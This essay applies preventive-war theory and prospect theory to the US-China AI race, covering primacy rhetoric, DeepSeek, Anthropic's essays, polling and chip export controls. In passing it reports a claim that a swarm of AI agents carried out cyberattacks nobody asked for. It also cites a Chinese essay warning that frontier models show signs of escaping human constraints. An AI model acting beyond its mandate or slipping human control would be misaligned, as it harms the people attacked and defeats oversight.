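The case for a preventive attack is strong only if all four answers support it. A leader who is 70% sure of each answer, and treats them as independent, should be only 24% sure that all four hold. The figure is higher if the answers tend to be true together, but a leader who is fairly confident of each one can still be far too confident in the conclusion.

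### Illusory windows and accurate forecasts

In *Causes of War*, Van Evera (1999) argues that large windows are rare but that leaders often imagine them. He calls Germany's window in 1914 unreal. He thinks Japan's in 1941 was large, but not large enough to make war worthwhile. He judges eight other attempts similarly, including France's in 1792 and 1870, the Confederacy's in 1861 and Israel's in 1956. He contrasts these ten cases with three preventive wars that succeeded: Japan's against Russia in 1904, Israel's in 1967 and the American-led war against Iraq in 1991.

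His explanation depends on how easily an attacker can conquer a defender. Suppose a rival grows from half a state's military strength to twice its strength. If an attacker needs only a slight superiority to win, the state could conquer its rival before the shift, but the rival could conquer it afterwards. If an attacker needs three times the defender's strength, neither could conquer the other before or after the shift, so the window is an illusion.

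This argument is partly convincing for 1914, when defenders had a large advantage. Russia's defeat in East Prussia suggests that Russia might have failed to overrun Germany even with more men and faster trains. However, German planners had to account for a French attack at the same time.

Copeland's theory of major war requires that leaders judge their state's decline correctly, and several cases support him. In an essay published alongside Levy's 2011 article, he traces Japan's fear to the restrictive trade policies of the Depression, which threatened its access to raw materials years before the oil embargo. On that view, the embargo sped up a decline that Japanese leaders already had reason to expect.

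Hitler's forecast in 1939 was also sound in this narrow sense. He told his generals that Germany's favourable position would last no more than two or three years. Germany had recently spent about twice as much on arms as Britain and France together, but according to figures in Van Evera, they had about one and a half times Germany's share of world manufacturing in 1929. Once Britain and France fully mobilised their industry, they could expect to regain the lead.

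Copeland and Van Evera disagree less than they seem to, because Copeland mainly asks whether power was shifting and Van Evera whether a state could gain by attacking before it did. The evidence from Germany and Japan supports Copeland on the first question and Van Evera on the second. Iraq in 2003 fits only Van Evera's account. He lists it as a window case in his lecture notes, *Military Power and the Causes of War*, where he describes windows as "common in perception, rare in reality".

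### Do states use their windows?

In 1984 the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow asked whether states jump through windows of opportunity, and he doubted that they usually do. His scepticism is a useful corrective to the idea that military advantage almost automatically tempts states to attack. But Levy points out that Lebow compared states mainly by their advantage at the time, not by how far they expected to decline. A state that is ahead and expects to stay ahead can wait, so its restraint is weak evidence about states that fear decline.

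Lebow later built a dataset of wars since 1648. In *The Past and Future of War*, he finds that rising, great and dominant powers rarely fought mainly for security or material interest, and much more often for standing, meaning their rank among other states. He also finds no support for power-transition theory. But because the dataset covers only wars, it cannot show how often states feared decline and did not fight. Standing and fear of decline are also hard to separate as motives, since a government may fight to protect its rank because it expects to lose it.

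Estimating the effect of decline requires comparing pairs of states that went to war with pairs that did not. In *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, Lemke (2003) defined the preventive motive in measurable terms, checked how often it was present when states fought, and estimated its effect on the probability of war. The motive was often present in both types of pairs he studied, but it had no consistent effect on whether they fought. If that is right, the fear of decline that historians find before wars may be just as common in peacetime.

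Levy doubts that Lemke's measure could have detected the effect. Lemke combined different kinds of power into one index, whereas leaders usually fear something specific. In the mid-1930s France worried most about the German army and Britain about German aircraft. The standard data on national power cover factors such as soldiers, industry and population, which change gradually. They would largely miss sudden shifts like the completion of the Trans-Siberian Railway in 1904 or Iraq's nuclear programme, which are the most dangerous kind in the bargaining model.

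Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, tried to measure expectations instead. They built a statistical model to predict states' future power and used it to calculate each state's expected chance of winning a later war. The higher a state's chance rose, the more likely another state was to start a war against it. Fearon's argument predicts this result, and their measure is closer to his theory than Lemke's measure is.

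The two findings can both be true if measured changes in power are a poor guide to war and expected changes are a better one. Neither finding settles whether states that fought had misjudged their own decline. Bell and Johnson's forecasts come from a model rather than cabinet records, and leaders may have believed something quite different. War between any two states in a given year is also very rare, so expected decline could raise its probability substantially and still leave peace much more likely.

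### What declining great powers usually did

MacDonald and Parent's *Graceful Decline?* (2011) avoids some of these problems by selecting cases of decline instead of cases of war. It compares 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power declined sharply relative to others, and examines how often the declining power retrenched. *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, a Belfer Center policy brief on the study, describes retrenchment as shifting burdens to allies, cutting military spending and personnel, and staying out of militarised disputes.

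Most of the 18 retrenched, and they did much better than those that tried something else. The rate of decline explained both how far a state cut back and how it did so. In the bargaining model, a fast shift in power makes attack more attractive, but great powers facing a fast decline could also choose to retrench.

According to Defense One (2018), MacDonald and Parent's later book reached much the same conclusion from 16 cases. They attribute the pattern to states' wish to stay solvent. A state that keeps commitments it can no longer afford risks its independence, so it makes sense to cut back promptly.

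The evidence on retrenchment has two limits. It measures decline by economic output, so the cases begin in 1870, when reliable figures start, but leaders sometimes fear other kinds of decline. Moltke feared Russian divisions and railways, and a ranking of economies would not necessarily show a crisis for Germany in 1914. States that did better after retrenching may also have been in less danger to begin with, since a government with friendly neighbours can cut its army more safely than one with a hostile power on its border.

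*When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* (Lee 2006) gives one peaceful and one violent response to decline from the same pair of countries. In the 1870s and 1880s Russia's economy fell behind Germany's, and Russia responded peacefully. In 1914 Germany feared decline and went to war.

### Powers whose growth has peaked

Beckley (2023), in *The Peril of Peaking Powers*, argues that the most dangerous country is one whose rise is stalling. Over the past 150 years, he writes, long periods of rapid growth gave such countries the means to challenge others, and lasting slowdowns then gave them a motive. A country that is still growing quickly has good reason to wait, but once growth slows, its leaders may try to seize markets, resources or territory before they lose the chance. In a related paper, *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, Beckley adds that past rising powers whose growth slowed also became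 more repressive at home.

Beckley's argument differs from the usual theory of preventive war, in which decline means losing ground to a rival. A state whose growth falls from 10% to 5% is still gaining on a rival that grows at 2%. Beckley's argument depends on disappointed expectations as well as power, which brings it close to loss framing, because a government that had counted on rapid growth may regard slower growth as a loss even though the country is richer every year.

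Germany and Japan are the obvious precedents, but neither is strong evidence that slow growth causes aggression. The surviving remarks of German leaders in 1914 are mostly about Russia's growth, not a slowdown in Germany. Japan's economic prospects were bleak in 1941, but largely because its earlier aggression had led to war in China and an American embargo.

Responsible Statecraft (2022), reviewing Beckley's book with Hal Brands, welcomes the attention to China's slowdown but disputes their use of the years before 1914 and 1941 to predict a similar danger in the coming decade. Noahpinion's *Book Review* takes the threat from China seriously but says someone should test the claim on a full set of historical conflicts. Beckley's later study examines a longer record, though it counts several kinds of aggression as well as war. His mechanism is plausible, but it supports a prediction of greater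 belligerence better than one of preventive attack.

### Why the record is misleading

Wars are well documented, but a window that no state used may leave almost no record. Van Evera suggests that perhaps ten of the wars he discusses, nine of them since 1756, would not have started without a real or imagined window. The share of such windows that led to war would be half if states saw 20 of them over the same period, but only one in 20 if they saw 200. Counting them would require an enormous amount of data on windows throughout history, so Van Evera instead tests his theory on Japan, Nazi Germany and the United States in the early 1950s.

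Some states had large windows of opportunity and did not attack. *The Dog That Didn't Bark* (2022), a University of Chicago thesis, examines why Germany did not try to dominate Europe by force in 1905, when it had a decisive advantage, but fought in 1914 on worse terms. Britain and France also had an opportunity in 1933, when they spent about twice as much on defence as Germany. By 1935 Germany was spending more than both of them combined. Hitler promised peace during those years, and his propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, later said that France should have attacked while Germany was weak.

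Britain and France made the mistake of fearing decline too little. Levy attributes British policy largely to a belief that Germany's advantage would be temporary. He also cites Scott Silverstone's argument that in 1936, when German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland, both governments feared that even a successful war would divide their publics and leave Europe unstable. Studying only states that started wars would leave out this kind of error and make leaders seem more alarmist than they are.

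Attackers would tend to look alarmist even if leaders judged decline accurately on average. Suppose ten governments face the same moderate decline, and some overestimate it while others underestimate it. The government that expects the steepest decline and is most optimistic about war is the most likely to attack. Historians who study that government will find bad estimates, but these show little about the judgement of the other nine.

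Acting on a forecast also changes the trend it predicted, as Germany did by going to war with Russia. Peaceful responses change it too. If a state finds allies or builds more weapons and the feared decline never comes, the original warning may look mistaken even though it prompted the response.

Measurements of power do not show what leaders believed, and leaders' own words are not always reliable either. In 1939, Hitler relied heavily on the argument that time was against Germany to win over sceptical generals. He may have believed it, but he also wanted territory in the east whatever the balance of power. Counting every leader who said "now or never" would exaggerate how often fear of decline caused a war, while relying on national statistics would miss leaders who sincerely feared something the statistics did not show.

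### How often fear of decline led to war

These problems make a precise base rate impossible, but the evidence suggests that great powers have usually declined without a preventive war. Most of MacDonald and Parent's 18 cases ended in retrenchment. Preventive attacks were more common where a state was already considering one. Of seven well-known cases since 1945 in which a government weighed attacking a suspected nuclear programme, four led to attacks. Those cases all involved hostile rivals and serious military planning, so they are weak evidence about decline in general.

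Trachtenberg found that in the early 1950s a window also changed how hard the United States pushed its rivals, without causing a war. American plans for West Berlin followed the same pattern as policy in Korea. In 1950 and 1951 officials planned only a mild response if the Soviet Union cut off the city. From 1952 they planned to send troops to reopen the roads, and to fight a general war if the city came under attack. Van Evera notes that Soviet policy became more cautious over the same years. He thinks the United States did not start a preventive war partly because its leaders expected the Soviet Union to catch up but not overtake them.

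Expecting a later conflict made states more likely to attack. Israel's leaders went to war with Egypt in 1956 believing that another war was inevitable. They also had few alternatives, because Egypt had just arranged to buy Czech arms and Israel had failed to get enough weapons from France or the United States. States that could find allies, rearm or wait for the shift in power to reverse had less reason to attack.

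Declining states were also more likely to fight when they had a promising plan for a quick victory. Lee studied 12 shifts in power between great powers from 1860 to 1945 and classified the declining state's military strategy in each. Some states planned to outflank or break through the enemy's army and paralyse it, as Germany did in France in 1940. Others expected to wear it down in a long series of battles. In the large majority of cases, states with the first kind of strategy went to war and those with the second stayed at peace.

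Lee suggests that a plan based on speed and surprise leads a government to expect few losses, but works only if the government attacks before its rival grows stronger. Such a plan must stay secret, so the rival may underestimate the danger and offer too little to prevent an attack. But there are only 12 cases, and a government that already wants war has a strong incentive to look for a plan that promises a short one. The plan may therefore be partly a result of the decision to fight, not only a cause of it.

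The number of great powers may matter as well, although there is less evidence for this. In Copeland's theory, a declining state among several great powers needs a clear military advantage before it attacks, because a long war would leave it weak relative to the powers that stayed out. If there are only two great powers, the declining state can risk war even when their military strength is nearly equal. The Cold War, the main modern contest between two great powers, never led to such a war, most likely because both sides had nuclear weapons.

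Type of government seems to affect how likely a state is to start a preventive war, but does not determine whether it will. Schweller (1992), in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, argued that declining authoritarian leaders had preferred preventive war and that no democracy had ever started one. Levy considers this too strong, though he finds it plausible that democracies face greater constraints. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 already counted against the claim that no democracy had started a preventive war, and the United States' invasion of Iraq in 2003 made that claim even harder to defend.

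## American AI primacy as the reference point

American officials have said since 2021 that they want AI primacy, meaning a clear national lead over every rival in the most capable AI and the resources behind it. Researchers therefore do not have to reconstruct the American reference point from diaries and minutes, as they do Germany's in 1914. A government that judges itself by primacy can count even a rival's ordinary progress as a loss.

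### How the goal grew

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, published its final report in March 2021. It warned that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans", as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. The commission set a target of staying at least two generations ahead of China in advanced microchips.

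Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in a September 2022 speech that the United States had tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but in fields such as advanced chips it now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". Unlike a two-generation lead, this goal gives a government no way to tell when it has succeeded, because a larger lead is always conceivable.

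Donald Trump replaced the word "lead" with "dominance". His executive order of 23 January 2025 made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In his introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), he called it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance. Taken literally, this is the most demanding of the three standards, because American policy would fall short if China seriously challenged the United States, even without overtaking it.

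Trump restated the goal several times in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development. On 13 September he told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead and that he wanted "to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). On 26 September he ruled out combining efforts with China, saying "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Three days later he said the contest would have only winners and losers, according to a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*特朗普：美中两国正在人工智能领域争夺领导地位 在这一领域只会有赢家和输家*, 2026).

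Officials have not agreed on what winning means. According to Transformer, many in the Biden administration feared that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance, so they tried to slow China down. David Sacks, Trump's first AI adviser, said the United States would win if the world ran on American technology. A sale of American chips to China can therefore count as a gain to an official who thinks like Sacks and a loss to one who wants the United States to have the most capable models.

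Some of this language is also salesmanship. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun a huge AGI project and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded this was only a sales pitch. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Official statements are therefore good evidence of the standard leaders set in public, but weaker evidence of the one they use to weigh risks.

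### One gap, three reference points

A goal can serve as a reference point even if nobody has reached it. In 1999 the psychologists Chip Heath, Richard Larrick and George Wu argued that people treat falling short of a goal much like a loss.

Suppose the best American model scored 45 points on some index of AI capability last year and the best Chinese model scored 35. This year they score 58 and 52. Both countries have improved, but the American lead has shrunk from ten points to six.

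American officials can now either carry on as they are or rush a new system into use without the usual safety tests. Rushing has a 50% chance of raising the American score to 62 and a 50% chance of causing an accident that cuts it to 53.5. The expected score is 57.75, slightly below the current 58. The table uses Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 value function, again with unweighted probabilities, and holds China's score at 52.

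| Reference point | This year's result | Score for carrying on | Score for rushing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance, as a ten-point lead | Loss of 4 | −7.6 | −7.4 | Rush |
| Parity with China | Gain of 6 | 4.8 | 4.5 | Carry on |
| America's own level last year | Gain of 13 | 9.6 | 9.3 | Carry on |

Only the officials who want to keep a ten-point lead take the gamble, and they only narrowly prefer it. If an accident would leave the American score below about 53.2, they would carry on like the other officials.

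The three standards also differ in how easily a country can meet them. The United States can beat last year's level through its own work. To keep a ten-point lead, it must gain at least as many points as China every year, even though China can copy methods that American laboratories had to discover. A country that judges itself by dominance will therefore experience losses more often than one that judges itself by progress, and a country that wants the largest possible lead may experience them almost always.

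In September 2026, Trump said that the United States was leading China "by a lot", which suggests that he did not feel behind. A leader who believes he already has primacy is not in a loss frame, and prospect theory predicts that he will avoid gambles that might lose it. Trump's refusal to slow down fits that prediction because he saw a slowdown as the most likely way to lose the lead. The theory would predict more risk-taking if he came to believe that the lead was gone.

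### The reaction to DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, first shown four months earlier. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Investors were mainly worried about profits rather than national rank, because they thought cheaper AI would reduce demand for chips.

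Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry but also described cheaper AI as a positive development. Sacks said that R1 "shows that the race was very competitive", and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI because it held American companies back regardless of whether China would do the same. The order had, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government.

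R1 cannot have caused Trump to revoke Biden's order, since he did so on the day DeepSeek released the model. Sacks cited R1 afterwards to defend the decision. Trump also signed the order setting the goal of dominance four days before Nvidia's shares fell, so he had stated the standard before most Americans had heard of DeepSeek. This timing makes the reference point more credible than one a historian chooses afterwards, but it doesn't support the idea that a sense of loss drove the change in policy.

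R1 did not make any American model worse, and it gave American companies a capable system they could download for free. Someone who compared American AI with its level a year earlier would have seen little to regret. But an unbiased official could also have found R1 alarming, because it was evidence that Chinese laboratories could come close to the frontier despite American chip restrictions. The reaction fits both loss framing and a sensible change of forecast, and Sacks's statement is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

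### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

Anthropic's essay *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible futures. The United States could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if the government tightens chip controls and stops Chinese laboratories from distilling American models, but the chance to do so may not last. Distillation means training a model on large numbers of answers from someone else's. In the good future, American models have the 12-24 month lead in 2028 and are pulling away. When an American laboratory makes a major advance, China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for something similar.

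In the bad future, Chinese models are "only a few months behind". Anthropic's introduction describes China catching up with and even overtaking the United States, but in the detailed scenario American models are still slightly better. Anthropic also puts the American lead in May 2026 at several months or more. The lead in the bad future therefore looks similar to the present one, and Anthropic treats the continuation of a modest American lead as a defeat. The target lead is roughly two to three and a half times the seven-month average that Epoch AI has measured since 2023.

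Anthropic has reasons for this that do not depend on framing. It expects far more powerful AI by 2028, so a few months could matter more than they do now. It also expects China to put its models to use faster across its economy and armed forces, which could outweigh a small American model lead. Still, in the essay Anthropic presents the choice in terms that suit a loss frame, warning against "squandering our advantage" and describing 2026 as a probable "breakaway opportunity". It recommends restricting chips and distillation and promoting American exports, and does not suggest using force.

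Four months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argued for slowing down. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up AI development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

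Amodei wrote that pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. He argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of Chinese projects, because a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" (discussed in Bauschard 2026, *The Race to What?*).

The United States can therefore use its lead to make time for safety, but the lead currently looks too short. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the risk of serious failures. If the lead is about seven months, slowing down alone could add at most that much time. The rest would have to come from an agreement with China or from measures that hold China back. Amodei asked for both, and Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry responded with hostility to Amodei's request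 to stop selling the country powerful chips.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in its arguments about China, because restrictions on Chinese laboratories would hurt its competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed rules for the race's pace. That is a reason to check the company's claims about China against other sources, though it does not make them wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, Amodei also proposed legal limits on how fast Anthropic itself could improve its models, which a pure sales pitch would be unlikely to include. He still insisted that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

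### What Americans think

In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race*, based on a survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Another 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a spring 2025 survey in which 2,000 people rated American leadership in developing and using AI from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). 37% chose 10, and 72% chose 6 or higher. When asked how concerned they would be if China became the world leader, 38% chose 10. Because the two surveys used different scales, these results can't show whether support for primacy rose or fell between them.

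RAND concludes that the public sees AI as a contest the country must win. The survey questions don't support a conclusion that strong. People can call a lead important without being willing to give anything up for it, and neither survey asked what they would give up or what risks they would take. They may not be willing to give up much. By the time of RAND's survey, Americans had made DeepSeek's chat program the most downloaded app in both main app stores. And 61% oppose a new data centre in their own community, according to a poll cited by Roytburg (2026) in *Trump tells Americans not to 'kill the golden goose'*.

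Many Americans also believe the United States has already lost its lead in AI. In June 2026, 36% told Pew that China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% said the United States was, 18% said the two were about equal and 33% were not sure. American models are ahead on most measures, so the belief in decline is much more widespread than the evidence supports.

Pew found that 43% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic thought China was ahead, compared with 30% of Republicans and people who lean Republican. But only 34% of the Democratic group called American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 54% of the Republican group. If believing in decline made people value primacy more, we would expect the opposite pattern. Many people who think China is ahead may not use primacy as their reference point. A president whose voters do use it would have a personal reason to avoid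 blame for losing the lead.

### From the goal to policy

A wish for primacy could lead a government to put economic pressure on its rival, neglect safety or accept a greater risk of war. The evidence is strongest for economic pressure. The Biden administration announced sweeping controls on chip sales to China three weeks after Sullivan called for the largest possible lead. In January 2025 Axios reporters, summarizing their private conversations with senior Biden officials, wrote that every move "was calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI ...". But the administration also wanted to keep the chips out of Chinese weapons, and it might have imposed some controls for that reason alone.

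Opponents of AI regulation have also invoked this goal. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026) describes the AI Action Plan as a call to remove "onerous regulations that hinder America's ability to lead". Trump dismissed Amodei's proposal as a conspiracy that would benefit China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*).

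But Trump may have opposed new rules regardless of what China did. He told reporters in Ireland that people were warning about "things that won't happen", and later compared the warnings to things he considers hoaxes, such as climate change. He and Amodei both believed the United States was ahead and wanted to keep it there. They disagreed about slowing down largely because they disagreed about how dangerous AI is.

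It is harder to show that the rivalry has made companies do less safety work. Anthropic predicts that a close race would put pressure on laboratories to release models without careful testing. But American companies also compete fiercely with one another, and Amodei blames commercial incentives for the danger of a race to the bottom on safety. The government has not dropped safety altogether either. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) more critically sums up the accord's terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

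The claim that this reference point makes American leaders more willing to take military risks is inferred from theory and history. Sullivan called for a larger lead and Trump for dominance, but neither statement proposed attacking China's AI programme. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first, not an attack. The exercise that the Center for a New American Security proposed is closer to military planning, but the center is a think tank and its proposal is not government policy. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing makes war more likely, partly because it speeds up the automation of warfare and leaves leaders less time to decide. This is plausible, but it concerns what might happen in a future crisis.

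### The case for seeking a large lead

Defenders of primacy can accept that it makes small losses feel large and still think it is the right goal. Anthropic argues that an overwhelming American advantage would deter aggression and give China more reason to cooperate on safety. It also argues that governments and companies are more likely to take safety seriously when no rival is close behind. The theory of preventive war partly supports the case for primacy, since a secure leader can safely hold off on attacking.

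The argument works best when officials want a lead of a definite size. In the example above, officials who wanted a 10-point lead and had 12 points would see their position as a gain and avoid the gamble. Officials who wanted the largest possible lead, or who regarded any serious challenge as a failure, might never feel secure enough to be cautious. Amodei's plan also requires a limited goal, because a government can give up part of its lead for safety only if it will accept a smaller one.

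A large lead could also provoke the rival it is supposed to deter. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

Fear of China's AI may be well founded in any case. Anthropic points to China's use of AI for censorship and for surveillance in Xinjiang, to hacking of companies and government agencies, and to military use of DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. A government that cared only about security would have to respond to some of these, but it would judge China's advances by what they let China do to the United States and whether American defences could stop it. Bauschard argues that a Chinese system that could break into American weapons undetected would be a serious threat, whereas a rise of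 one place on a general ranking might change nothing. A government concerned only with security could find a Chinese advance in factory robots or medical research harmless or even welcome, while one seeking primacy would count it as a loss.

American policy has been less focused on AI primacy than American speeches suggest. The Trump administration has allowed some sales of advanced chips to China, which would make little sense if the lead in models outweighed everything else. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump refused to combine efforts with China just after the summit that produced this agreement. He seems to want primacy, export revenue and a working relationship with Xi Jinping, and his statements don't make clear how much risk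 he would accept for primacy alone.

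## Chip export controls and Beijing's view of its position

Limiting the advanced chips that China can buy is one of the main ways the United States has pursued its lead in AI. These limits could give Chinese leaders a preventive motive, but only if the limits seriously reduce China's computing power and the leaders expect the shortage to leave China permanently behind.

### From October 2022 to November 2026

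On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips, and the machines for making them, to China. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the aim was to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, then made versions for China that fell below the limits. A year later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS changed how it measured performance so that the limits covered some of those versions. BIS also began requiring licences for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) reports that BIS reaffirmed this requirement in May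 2026.

In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip. By then the controls covered chips, the tools for making chips and key components of those tools. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes this sequence of controls as an attempt to trap China in a "technological cul-de-sac". In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS issued a worldwide licensing system meant to stop China from getting chips through other countries. The Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the system.

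Trump has both tightened and loosened the controls. In April 2025 his administration required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, and in August it approved sales in return for 15% of the proceeds. In December he said Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 if the United States received 25%, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials now consider H200 applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. A seller may ship China at most half as many of these chips as it ships to American customers.

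The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Until then, Chinese companies could rent American chips in data centres abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sellers now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

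### Effects on China's computing power

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power, equivalent to about 880,000 H100s compared with Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's main constraint is memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign memory in 2026. If it then had only Chinese memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

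Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. They can use more than they own by renting chips abroad, and some have bought smuggled chips. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Part of their evidence is that China records importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records exporting to China.

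Some of the difference between the Taiwanese and Chinese figures has legitimate causes. Taiwan records where a server goes first, while China records where it was made, and the figures include ordinary servers. But the servers that reach China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests AI hardware. SemiAnalysis sells data of this kind, so it benefits from attention to the discrepancy, but its size is hard to explain without some smuggling.

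Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* forecasts how many times more computing power the United States will have than Chinese firms can use, under both lenient and strict American policies.

| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows strongly | Gap in 2030 if it grows weakly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent chips from American cloud companies | 7 times | 3 times | 5 times |
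| Enforce the controls strictly and withdraw H200 licences | 12 times | 5 times | 17 times |

American policy largely determines the gap in 2027, but by 2030 China's own factories matter at least as much. A strict policy combined with strong Chinese production leaves the same gap as a lenient policy combined with weak production.

The effect on Chinese models is harder to measure. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told Congress that the controls had slowed Chinese AI in the near term, but he also pointed to a shortage of money. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. China would therefore have much less computing power even without the controls. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, warns that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.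 That lag would be longer than their average since 2023, but within the range Epoch AI has measured.

### Whether Beijing thinks it is losing

Chinese officials openly say that China is behind in AI. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, that the country should face up to its gaps in AI and redouble its efforts. The latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome the controls, with a focus on chips. Officials also reject the idea that the United States should dominate AI. Premier Li Qiang warned in July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

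China is behind in AI, but it was much further behind in 2017, when a government plan set the goal of making it the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Leaders who compare China's position with 2017 should see a large gain, but those who use the 2030 goal as their reference point may see a loss, especially as the date approaches.

The strongest official Chinese language about AI concerns the danger of losing control of it. In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. If the Party takes the prospect of an intelligence explosion seriously, it has some reason to fear that a rival will achieve one first. But if its main fear is losing control of AI, it also has a reason to want both China and the United States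 to go more slowly.

Specialists outside the Chinese government mostly doubt that it sees the contest as a sprint to AGI. CNAS compared four interpretations of what China is doing and concluded that the truth is a mix of all four. AGI is a rising priority for Beijing, but it is not the "North Star" it is in Silicon Valley. Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, thinks Chinese policymakers are competing in several other races: making models cheaper to run, spreading them through the economy and putting AI into machines. The Carnegie Endowment likewise says Beijing is betting that AI dominance will come from robotics.

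China has a better claim to be winning some of these races. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads. The Chinese company Unitree reported making more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. But Chan attributes China's priorities partly to its shortage of chips and capital, so its leaders might care more about AGI if they had more of both. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, already talk about trying to build AGI.

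China can also act as a fast follower, letting American companies pay for discoveries and then copying them cheaply. Chinese laboratories learn from published research and, according to American companies, from distilling American models. An American breakthrough would not be a final defeat for a fast follower, because it could copy the breakthrough. The strategy would fail if AI began to improve itself so quickly that the leader moved further ahead every month. China might also learn how a breakthrough worked but lack the computing power to use it on the same scale.

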